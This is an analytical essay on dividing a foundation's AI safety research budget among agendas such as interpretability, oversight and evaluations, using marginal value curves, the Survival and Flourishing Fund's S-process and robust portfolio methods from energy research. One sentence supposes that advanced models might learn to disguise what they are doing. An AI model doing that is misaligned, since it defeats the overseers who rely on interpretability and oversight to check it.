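A foundation whose panel ranks interpretability first and robustness last still doesn't know whether to give interpretability $5 million or $15 million. That depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as an agenda gets more funding, and on how much other funders already spend there. Scores don't determine the amount either. If a dollar for interpretability did five times as much good as a dollar for robustness at every level of funding, the foundation should give interpretability the whole budget. If interpretability ran out of good researchers to fund after a few million dollars, robustness might deserve a large grant despite its low score.

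### The rule of equal marginal value

A marginal value curve shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. It normally slopes downwards, because researchers spend money on their best projects first.

A budget is best divided when the last dollar does the same amount of good in every agenda that gets a grant. If the next dollar would do more good in scalable oversight than in alignment theory, the foundation should move a dollar from theory to oversight. Each such move lowers the marginal value of oversight and raises that of theory, until the two are equal. An agenda should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar does in the funded agendas.

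To get amounts, the foundation needs a formula for the curves. A simple one is

marginal value of agenda i = a_i ÷ (s_i + x_i)

Here x_i is the foundation's grant and s_i is what other funders already spend, both in millions of dollars. The weight a_i is higher for better agendas. At the best division, every funded agenda has the same marginal value, λ, so

x_i = a_i ÷ λ − s_i

The grants must add up to the budget, B. Adding this equation up over the funded agendas gives

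1 ÷ λ = (B + sum of s_i) ÷ (sum of a_i)

If the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, other funders spend $2 million on each agenda, and the budget is $20 million, then 1 ÷ λ is (20 + 10) ÷ 15, or 2. Interpretability should get 5 × 2 − 2, or $8 million, and the others should get $6 million, $4 million, $2 million and nothing. The foundation's respondent divided the money in exactly this way. If the formula had given robustness a negative amount, the foundation would have set robustness's grant to zero and recalculated the rest without it.

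The foundation would reach the same answer by handing out the money a little at a time, always to the agenda where it does the most good. The first $500,000 goes to interpretability alone. Its marginal value has then fallen to that of oversight, and the two share the next $1.5 million. Evaluations start receiving money once the foundation has spent $2 million, and theory once it has spent $6 million. Robustness would receive money only if the budget exceeded $20 million. A foundation with only $6 million should therefore give $3 million to interpretability, $2 million to oversight, $1 million to evaluations and nothing to theory or robustness. Interpretability's share is then 50 percent, compared with 40 percent of a $20 million budget, even though opinions of the research are the same.

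The formula assumes that marginal value halves when an agenda's total funding doubles. This assumption is convenient, and the grants depend heavily on it. Raising (s_i + x_i) to a power makes the curves steeper or flatter. In every row of this table, the values of the first dollar to each agenda are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1.

| Fall in marginal value when total funding doubles | Interpretability | Oversight | Evaluations | Theory | Robustness |
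|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 29% | $11.0m | $6.3m | $2.7m | $0.1m | $0 |
| 50% | $8.0m | $6.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m | $0 |
| 75% | $6.0m | $5.2m | $4.2m | $3.1m | $1.6m |

Misallocating money does less harm than the sums involved might suggest. Under the original formula, an agenda's total value is its weight multiplied by the logarithm of its total funding. If the foundation gave every agenda $4 million, it would misallocate $6 million but still do as much good as a perfect division of $16.6 million.

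A funder can also use λ as a bar and judge each grant separately by whether its last dollar does at least that much good. Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams do something similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) reprints a letter quoting Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who says a grant has to produce 1,000 units of value per dollar. By that standard, the funder would pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the Jones Act, an American shipping law, ten years early. The bar was about 2,000 before the teams expanded their giving. A bigger budget should lower the bar, since the funder spends further down every curve. In the example, λ falls from 0.5 with $20 million to 0.3 with $40 million.

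### Money from other funders

Now suppose other funders raise their spending on interpretability from $2 million to $8 million. The panel thinks as highly of the research as before, but 1 ÷ λ becomes (20 + 16) ÷ 15, or 2.4, and the best grants change.

| Agenda | Grant before | Grant after | Total from all funders before | Total from all funders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $8.0m | $4.0m | $10.0m | $12.0m |
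| Scalable oversight | $6.0m | $7.6m | $8.0m | $9.6m |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | $4.0m | $5.2m | $6.0m | $7.2m |
| Alignment theory | $2.0m | $2.8m | $4.0m | $4.8m |
| Robustness | $0 | $0.4m | $2.0m | $2.4m |

Interpretability, the top-ranked agenda, now gets only the third-largest grant. Other funders added $6 million to it, but its total rises by only $2 million because the foundation moves $4 million of its own money elsewhere. If others spent $14 million or more on interpretability, the foundation should give it nothing, even if the whole panel ranked it first. Keeping the old grants would cost the foundation the equivalent of about $900,000. Robustness's $400,000 grant may be too small to be useful, but the foundation could spread that money over the other four agendas and lose the equivalent of only about $40,000.

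To find out what others spend, the organisers can start with Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources. They should add their best estimate of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and leave out work that shares an agenda's name but wouldn't replace what the foundation wants to fund.

These figures can change quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next wave of safety money depended on AI companies' stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of several big safety funders' wealth depends on AI, so a crash could shrink their giving to every agenda at once. If other funders halved their spending on all five agendas, the best grants would be 7.3, 5.7, 4, 2.3 and 0.7 million. The foundation may be unable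 to agree on how likely this is, a problem the next section addresses.

Other funders may also react to the foundation's grants. According to the website of Lightcone Commons, a platform for joint grantmaking, everyone wants to give last because a donor who lets others pay for the popular projects has more left for the things that only they care about. If another funder withdraws 50 cents for each dollar the foundation gives to interpretability, interpretability gains only 50 cents. The other funder redirects the 50 cents it withdrew to whatever it prefers, which may be better or worse than what the foundation would have chosen.

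### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to make, asks its advisers to draw the curves themselves. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and sets out the main steps in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

Nearly all applicants that reach the evaluation have already received a Speculation Grant, an early payment that guarantees them a place in the round. The advisers, known as recommenders, then give each application a marginal value curve, which they revise as they discuss the applications with one another. Meanwhile, Tallinn draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct more of the money. The software combines both sets of curves, and Tallinn and the recommenders can simulate what would happen if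 he relied more on one person and less on another. In 2025, he could also make some adjustments at the end.

In an early round, the software gave the recommenders turns. On each turn, it put $1,000 of one recommender's money into whichever application then had the highest marginal value on that person's curves. An imaginary applicant called "hold" stood for saving the money for later rounds. This is the same step-by-step procedure as in the foundation's example, but it spends several people's money and on each turn accounts for what the other recommenders have already funded.

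The rounds have grown large. The second round of 2023 came to $21.29 million, including $9.62 million recommended by another programme, Lightspeed Grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2024, the fund had twelve recommenders and ran a main track and two others, on fairness and on freedom, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The 2025 round also had twelve recommenders and three tracks. It recommended $34.33 million, more than the estimated $10 million to $20 million, and about $29 million of the total went to AI, according to JuanGarcia's *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement* gave a range of $14 million to $28 million for the three tracks, plus $2 million to $4 million each for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

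| 2025 track | Recommenders | Estimate beforehand | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |

A simulated recommender, described below, directed the remaining $3.58 million. The average Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom recommenders more, or the Fairness recommenders may have seen fewer good uses for money, and the published totals don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a funder who uses this method still has to judge the advisers, and that judgment can move as much money as the advisers' own judgments about research.

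### Strengths and faults of the S-process

The process suits a panel whose members disagree. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that all of them find acceptable. In 2025, the research organisation PIBBSS received a recommendation of $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from the Freedom track. Averaging everyone's opinions might have ranked such a project low. Larks, who took part in an earlier round, adds from memory that evaluators don't all have to look at every application. Generous and severe recommenders also have equal influence, because the software uses only one person's curves when it allocates that person's money.

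The drawback is that wide but moderate support has little effect on funding. To correct for this, the fund uses a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated adviser that allocates money according to the average of everyone's curves. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated adviser and the other $243,000 from the three tracks.

A single enthusiast can also fund something that the others consider harmful. In the early round, the lowest value a recommender could enter was zero, so a project they thought dangerous got the same value as one they thought useless. The other recommenders could try to persuade the enthusiast, but their objections did not affect the software's calculations. Letting people enter negative values would at least make the objections visible, though someone would have to decide how many objections should stop a grant.

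Larks thinks recommenders have less incentive to be dishonest than under other systems. That is plausible for exaggeration, since overstating a favourite's value only changes the order in which recommenders spend their own money. But a recommender can still gain by hiding a preference. Suppose two recommenders have $2 million each and spend it in turns of $1 million. Both like interpretability best, and it can use at most $2 million. The first recommender's next choice is theory, and the second's is robustness. If both are honest, each puts $1 million into interpretability and $1 million into their next choice. If the first pretends to have no interest in interpretability, the second pays for all of it, theory gets $2 million and robustness gets nothing. Larks also points out that even honest recommenders can end up with odd-looking portfolios, because someone else may have funded all their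 favourites first.

People who helped build the S-process software also built Lightcone Commons, which addresses the same problem between funders. When several funders want to support a project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. This removes the advantage of waiting for others to pay, but a funder can still save money by hiding its interest, because only funders who say they want the project share the cost.

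The shape of the curves can also distort grant sizes. In the early round, recommenders set three things for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, how many dollars would be useful, and the shape of the curve between those points, which was a straight line by default. Suppose a project's first dollar is worth 10, its line reaches zero at $200,000, and the software stops adding money once the next dollar is worth less than 4. The project gets $120,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, the line falls half as fast and the grant doubles to $240,000, even if the extra plans are poor.

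Asking what each sum would buy makes such claims easier to check. Balsa Research, a small think tank working on the Jones Act, gives this information in the letter that Mowshowitz reprints. With $250,000 it could carry on much as now and hire an editor. With $650,000 it could grow as fast as it thinks realistic. Two more analysts at about $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at about $80,000 account for nearly all of the difference. A recommender who disagreed about the value of the second analyst could draw the curve to reflect that.

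### What the three formats leave out

Drawing curves takes more work than answering a survey, so a foundation may prefer to start from ratings, comparisons or budgets and fill in what is missing.

Ratings lack a unit, so the grants depend on how the foundation converts ratings into money. If it uses its respondent's ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 as the weights in the formula, and other funders spend $2 million on each agenda, the grants are $5.1, $5.1, $3.7, $3.7 and $2.3 million. With the conversion that Gekker and colleagues used, interpretability and oversight get $10 million each and the other three agendas get nothing. To supply a unit, the respondent would have to estimate how much good a grant of a stated size would do, which is no longer a simple rating.

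Pairwise comparisons between agendas don't show whether adding money to an agenda is better than leaving it unspent, or how the value of extra money changes as an agenda's funding grows. Including a "keep in reserve" option solves the first problem. For the second, the organisers can vary how much money each agenda already has. They could ask, "Would you rather add a million to interpretability when it has 10 million, or to robustness when it has 2 million?" If the respondent can't choose, they value the extra million equally in either agenda at those funding levels. A series of these questions traces out how the value of extra money changes for each agenda, though each new funding level adds more pairs to an already long list.

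A budget allocation fixes one point on each funded agenda's curve. If the respondent has divided the money as well as she can, the four curves have the same height at her allocations of 8, 6, 4 and 2 million. The foundation can then use the formula and the figures for other funders to calculate weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2 for these agendas, and at most 1 for robustness, which got nothing.

The same answer also fits straight-line curves of equal steepness, which could produce the earlier split of a $40 million budget into $12, $10, $8, $6 and $4 million.

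### Asking about two budgets

To find out which curves fit better, the foundation can ask the respondent to divide $40 million as well. Suppose she gives the amounts that the formula predicts:

| Agenda | Share of $20m | Share of $40m | Increase | Part of the extra $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $8.0m | $14.7m | $6.7m | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | $6.0m | $11.3m | $5.3m | 27% |
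| Dangerous-capability evaluations | $4.0m | $8.0m | $4.0m | 20% |
| Alignment theory | $2.0m | $4.7m | $2.7m | 13% |
| Robustness | $0 | $1.3m | $1.3m | 7% |

The increases are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 3 to 2 to 1. These are the weights, and the foundation has found them without knowing what other funders spend. An agenda gets a large share of the extra money if its curve falls slowly and little if it falls steeply. If the respondent had answered 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 million instead, all five increases would have been equal, which would have been evidence for the straight lines.

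The foundation can now estimate the best division of any budget in between and work out how to respond to other funders. If they add $6 million to interpretability, the foundation treats this money as its own and divides $26 million, which gives $10 million to interpretability and $7.6, $5.2, $2.8 and $0.4 million to the other areas. It then subtracts the $6 million interpretability already has and grants the remaining $4 million, the same result as before. This shortcut also works for other downward-sloping curves, as long as the subtraction doesn't leave a negative number.

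When respondents divide two budgets, they only compare agendas with one another, so their answers don't show how fast all the curves fall together. The foundation can divide the money without knowing this shared rate, but needs it to decide how much to keep in reserve. To help estimate it, the foundation could also ask, "How much good would the last dollar of the 40 million do, compared with the last dollar of the 20 million?" Under the formula, the answer is 60 percent.

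The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, because each is the difference between two rough answers. If a respondent rounds her second answer to 15, 11, 8, 5 and 1 million, robustness's share of the extra money falls from 7 percent to 5. An agenda that gets nothing in the smaller budget may become worth funding only at $35 million, so its increase would understate its share of the money beyond that point. Averaging over a panel reduces the rounding errors but not this understatement.

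The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done something similar with real grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it reran the 2025 round with $5 million and $15 million more to spend, as a guide for other donors. These are some of the results:

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Extra with $5m more | Extra with $15m more |
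|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

METR, which tests what AI models can do, received 1.6 percent of the original recommendations but would get 8 percent of an extra $15 million. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, received 6 percent and would get 1.5 percent. A donor who copied the original proportions would therefore give the AI Futures Project almost four times as much as METR, although under the recommenders' curves METR would get more than five times as much of the new money. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, would get $90,000 of the first $5 million and $10,000 of the next $10 million, so the recommenders apparently thought it had nearly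 all the money it could use well.

The figures for $15 million are less certain than those for $5 million. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders extended only $5 million beyond the original budget, so the fund had to assume how he would have divided the other $10 million among them.

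## Choosing a portfolio when experts disagree about the future

The value of the next dollar depends on how the future goes. A grant for alignment theory may do a lot of good if researchers have fifteen years to build on it, but very little if they have three. Panel members who expect different futures will therefore draw different value curves, and the foundation has to divide its $20 million without knowing whose curves are right.

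Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this situation deep uncertainty. The parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces affect one another, how probable the possibilities are, and how good or bad the outcomes would be.

Alignment researchers and their funders disagree about all three. People polled before the 2026 summit on existential risk gave dates from 2027 to 2045 for when there would be an even chance that AI could do most jobs. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Some attendees thought alignment might be solvable and developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.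 They also disagreed about what would count as failure, and one respondent would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still shaped a future without humans as they exist today.

### What an average hides

Suppose half the foundation's panel expects AI to transform society within five years (short timelines) and the other half expects this to take more than fifteen (long timelines). The first half favours work that could help soon, and the second half ranks the agendas in the opposite order.

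| Agenda | Short-timeline half | Long-timeline half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Robustness | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Interpretability | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Alignment theory | 0% | 40% | 20% |

Every panel member has a strong preference, but these preferences cancel out in the average, so the panel appears to have none. Scores at the summit for work on misaligned AI were similarly split, which could not be seen from the average.

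An even division might still be a good compromise, but the average isn't evidence of that, because nobody on the panel has considered how an even division would turn out. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015), in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, warn that the best decision under uncertainty need not be an average of the best decisions for each known future. They cite a study of solar power research in which the best plan for a known future was to spend heavily at first and very little later, while the best plan under uncertainty was to spend moderately at first and heavily later. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) adds that averaging hides disagreement and leaves decision makers with less flexibility.

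### Asking about one future at a time

The foundation can instead ask for priorities in each of several possible futures. It starts by describing two to four futures precisely enough that someone could later check which one came true. "By the end of 2031, AI can do more than 90 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025" is better than "timelines are short". Combining two dates with two levels of alignment difficulty would make four futures.

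Each respondent then divides the $20 million once for each future, including futures they consider unlikely, and separately states how probable each future is. This is manageable with four futures and five budget lines, but would not be with fifty lines. Respondents may answer carelessly about a future they find far-fetched, so the organisers should check whether those who think it likely divide the money differently from everyone else.

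The foundation should keep these answers separate, because they show what the panel disagrees about. If both halves of the panel give similar budgets when they assume the same timeline, whether short or long, they disagree only about timelines. If their budgets still differ, they disagree about which research works, and better forecasts of AI progress won't settle that.

Conditional budgets show what each person would do in each future, but not how badly a portfolio designed for one future would do in another. To find this out, the organisers draft a few complete portfolios and ask how much good each would do in each future. The unit has to be the same throughout, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk removed. Suppose portfolio A is mostly evaluations and oversight, portfolio B is mostly theory and interpretability, and the third portfolio divides the money evenly between A and B.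 The panel's answers might be these:

| Portfolio | Payoff if timelines are short | Payoff if timelines are long | Regret if short | Regret if long | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Even mix | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A portfolio's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best portfolio for that future. If the foundation picks B and timelines turn out to be short, it gets 2 when it could have had 10, so its regret is 8. Under the minimax regret rule, the foundation chooses the portfolio with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the mix. The mix does tolerably well in both futures, though it is the best in neither, and this is what Lempert and his colleagues mean by a robust strategy.

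They also recommend strategies that adapt to new information. In their own example, global sustainable development, they found no fixed strategy that was robust. The foundation could spend $15 million now and decide in two years where to spend the other $5 million. If it thought the two futures equally likely and could find out which was coming before spending anything, the expected payoff would rise from 7, for the mix, to 9.5. That gain of 2.5 is the most that waiting could add. The real gain is lower because the evidence will be ambiguous and money held back may arrive too late if timelines are short.

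### When regret and expected value disagree

Someone who is willing to put a probability on short timelines, p, can compare expected values instead:

expected value of A = 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

expected value of B = 2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p

expected value of the mix = 7

The mix is best when p lies between 2/7 and 4/7, or about 29 and 57 percent. Two board members who put the probability at 35 and 55 percent would therefore choose the same portfolio, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement.

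Outside that range, the two methods give different answers. If p is 0.9, A has an expected value of 9.3, so choosing the mix gives up 2.3. If p is 0.6, A's expected value is only 7.2, and choosing the mix gives up almost nothing. Minimax regret selects the mix in both cases because it does not use p.

The mix does so well on expected value partly because of falling returns. Half of A's payoff plus half of B's would be 6 in each future, but the panel gave the mix 7 because it judged that the first $10 million for each kind of work does more good than the second. If returns were constant, the mix's maximum regret would be 4, still the smallest of the three. But either A or B would always have a higher expected value than the mix, except when p is 3/7 and all three tie. A funder that thinks returns are constant therefore has a reason to mix only if it cares about regret.

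The most obvious fault of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. A future with a 1 percent chance counts as much as one with a 99 percent chance, as long as it is on the list. Whoever writes the list has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a crude judgment of probability.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose an enthusiast proposes a theory institute that would be worth 0 if timelines are short and 16 if they are long. The best possible payoff under long timelines rises from 9 to 16, so the maximum regrets become 13 for A, 8 for B, 9 for the mix and 10 for the institute. The rule now selects B instead of the mix, although their payoffs haven't changed and the foundation won't fund the institute. An applicant who exaggerates can therefore change how the foundation divides its money without receiving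 any of it. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis saw a similar effect in energy research, where minimax regret tended to recommend larger budgets because the most optimistic forecasts determined the result.

A better version uses the experts' probabilities without averaging them. For each expert, the foundation calculates every portfolio's expected value using that expert's probabilities, then its regret relative to the portfolio that does best under them. If all the experts put p between 0.6 and 0.9, A is best for every expert and has no regret, while the mix has a regret of up to 2.3, so the rule picks A. If their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9, the rule favours the mix again. This seems the most defensible way to use regret, though one expert with an extreme estimate can still have a lot of influence.

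### Forecasts from energy research

Governments that fund energy research have a similar problem. They must divide money among technologies whose prospects are uncertain, and specialists in each technology have reasons to favour it. Researchers have spent more than a decade turning expert judgments into portfolios for these governments.

*Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) used answers that about 100 experts gave between 2009 and 2011. Experts in six areas, such as solar power and energy storage, first recommended a US government research budget for their own area. They then forecast what the technologies would cost in 2030 under business as usual, and with half, one and ten times their recommended budget. For each cost, they gave a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles.

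In every area, most experts wanted more than the government was spending. Nobody had asked them to consider trade-offs between areas, so their recommendations did not form a portfolio. Their forecasts were more useful, because Chan and Diaz Anadon could put them into a model of the US energy system and compare the benefits of different portfolios in the same units. They found that energy storage and solar power offered the greatest returns, and that the best portfolio was very different from actual spending. An alignment funder could also ask specialists to forecast what money would achieve in their own field and have somebody else make the trade-offs. Copying the model would be harder, because no equivalent exists for estimating how much progress in interpretability would reduce risk.

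To keep the calculation manageable, Chan and Diaz Anadon used the forecasts of one "representative" expert per area, whose estimates were close to the average. Like averaging, this removes the disagreement before anyone can see whether it matters.

In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo kept some of the disagreement. They used forecasts that three teams, at Harvard, the Italian institute FEEM and the University of Massachusetts (UMass), had collected from different experts. Each of five technologies could get low, medium or high spending, which made 243 possible portfolios. For each portfolio, they estimated the cost of limiting global warming to 2°C under each team's forecasts. They discarded any portfolio that was dominated, meaning that another was at least as good under all three sets of forecasts and better under at least one. That left 13. This table shows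 the regrets for four of them, in trillions of dollars, calculated from the published costs.

| Portfolio | Research spending per year | Regret by Harvard's forecasts | Regret by FEEM's forecasts | Regret by UMass's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by UMass's forecasts | $47m | 1.35 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Best if all three teams count equally | $59m | 0.48 | 1.69 | 0.07 |
| Smallest maximum regret | $78m | 0.19 | 1.42 | 1.02 |
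| Best by Harvard's and FEEM's forecasts | $239m | 0 | 0 | 4.86 |

The last portfolio is best under two of the three teams' forecasts, but it would be a very expensive mistake if the third team were right. The portfolio with the smallest maximum regret isn't the best under any team's forecasts. Seven of the 13 portfolios were not chosen by any rule the researchers tried. The researchers argue that decision makers should see these too, since a minister may choose one for good reasons that no formula includes.

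All 13 portfolios include high spending on electricity from biomass, and none has low spending on nuclear power. People who trust different forecasts can agree on those two points and focus their discussion on solar power and biofuels, where the forecasts conflict most. The foundation could look for similar agreement among its conditional budgets. In the example of the divided panel, both halves give robustness 20 percent, so the foundation could make that grant while the panel continues to debate theory.

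Baker, Bosetti and Salo call their application a proof of concept. It relies on one energy model and one climate target, and they expect other models to rank the portfolios differently. *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023) extended the approach to conflicts between models.

When the formal rules give different results, a funder can gather more information before choosing. In the comparison by Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis, the rules differed most on nuclear power and carbon capture. The researchers went back to the original surveys and found that the most unusual nuclear forecasts came from very few experts, and that the carbon capture results depended heavily on a single team. They recommend giving weaker surveys less weight or interviewing more experts, which they expect to cost far less than the information is worth.

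### Agreeing on a portfolio without agreeing on weights

Sometimes a panel agrees on the scores but not on how much each criterion should count. Liesiö (2008) develops robust portfolio modelling with several colleagues in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*. This method lets the panel give a range of weights instead of a single figure. A computer then finds every portfolio that no other portfolio dominates across that range. Projects in all of these portfolios are called core, projects in none are exterior, and the rest are borderline.

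Suppose the foundation can properly fund two of its five agendas. The panel has scored all five out of 10 on importance and tractability, but agrees only that importance should get between 40 and 70 percent of the weight and tractability the rest.

| Agenda | Importance | Tractability | Score with 40% on importance | Score with 70% on importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
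| Scalable oversight | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Alignment theory | 7 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Robustness | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Interpretability is core, because it belongs in the best pair whatever the weights. Theory and robustness are exterior. Oversight and evaluations are borderline, and evaluations are the better choice if importance has less than half the weight. The panel therefore has to settle only whether importance should count for more than tractability. The core and exterior agendas will keep their status if the panel later narrows the range of weights, but may lose it if a new member insists on a wider range.

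*Foresight within ERA-NETs* (Brummer, Könnölä and Salo, 2008) describes how this method was used to prepare an international research programme on wood. Researchers and industrialists proposed and rated research topics online, the model identified promising ones, and workshop participants discussed the results before the funders developed joint calls for proposals. Because participants could change the list, it is hard to tell how much the model affected the final choice.

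There is less sign of influence in energy policy. In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, Díaz Anadón, Baker and Bosetti say that government choices about energy research are generally opaque and that getting policymakers to accept this kind of analysis is a major challenge. No published account appears to show a government changing its research budget because of these studies. For Resources for the Future's *The Value of Advanced Energy Funding*, 26 experts forecast the effects of extra US funding, but the amounts were based on a bill already on its way to becoming the Energy Act of 2020. A foundation should find it easier to act on the results if it has a small board and commissions the analysis itself.

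### Spreading the money or concentrating it

The most common reason to fund several agendas is that each has diminishing returns, which is true even when everyone agrees about the future. Funding several agendas also helps a foundation learn, since a small grant for theory can show whether a bigger one would be worthwhile. That knowledge is only useful if the foundation is prepared to move money in response to the results.

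Diversification also protects against the failure of any one agenda, but how well it does so depends on why agendas fail. Suppose one success would be enough, and an agenda has a 30 percent chance of success with $10 million or a 40 percent chance with $20 million. If two agendas succeed or fail independently, giving each $10 million produces at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent

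This is better than 40 percent. But if both agendas depend on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the probability is only 30 percent, and the foundation should have put all its money into one. Interpretability and scalable oversight might both fail, for example, if advanced models learned to disguise what they were doing. Liesiö similarly distinguishes risks that affect a single project, which funders can manage within that project, from risks that several projects share, which need managing across the whole portfolio. The foundation can learn more by asking the panel what would make each agenda fail, and looking for repeated answers, than by counting the agendas it funds.

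A small funder has a good case for concentrating its money. If its grants barely change an agenda's total funding, returns hardly fall as it gives more, so it does the most good by giving everything to the best agenda. Agendas may also need a minimum sum to achieve anything, and a foundation with two staff members can't supervise five fields well. The foundation may spare itself embarrassment by reducing the chance that its own grants achieve nothing, but other people's safety depends on the whole field's portfolio. If other funders have already paid for something like portfolio A, the foundation can bring the field closer to an even mix by putting all its money into B.

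The energy studies support both sides. Baker and Solak (2011) found that the best portfolio for a given budget was highly diversified. But in the seven papers that Díaz Anadón and colleagues compared, portfolios became less diverse as budgets shrank, and some technologies received no funding. The foundation's best grants followed the same pattern when its budget was only $6 million.

### What an even budget means

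A respondent who gives every agenda $4 million may be hedging between futures, or may think returns fall quickly. She may also have no preference, or be showing the equal-split tendency that budget forms encourage. The foundation can ask three more questions to find out:

| Reason for the even budget | She divides the money assuming short timelines | She compares her budget with one that gives $12m to an agenda of her choice and $2m to each of the others | She sees a form that lists evaluations on three lines |
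|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Favours agendas that could help soon | Prefers her own | Gives evaluations the same total |
| Falling returns | Stays roughly even | Prefers her own | Gives evaluations the same total |
| No preference | Stays roughly even | Doesn't mind | May give any total |
| The form | Stays roughly even | Prefers the concentrated one | Gives evaluations more |

The second question has to involve a large change, because someone who has divided the money carefully thinks the last dollar does about as much good in each agenda. She won't object to moving only $200,000 from one to another, so she will seem to have no preference. Respondents can also have several reasons at once, and the follow-up questions introduce their own distortions, so the table is better for interpreting a panel's general pattern than for identifying one person's reasons.

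If the even budgets turn out to be hedges, the foundation shouldn't treat them as advice about a single future and then hedge again. If a respondent gives theory $4 million because she thinks long timelines are unlikely, and the foundation then cuts that amount for the same reason, it discounts theory a second time. Conditional budgets avoid this because respondents leave the odds out of their answers and the foundation applies them once.
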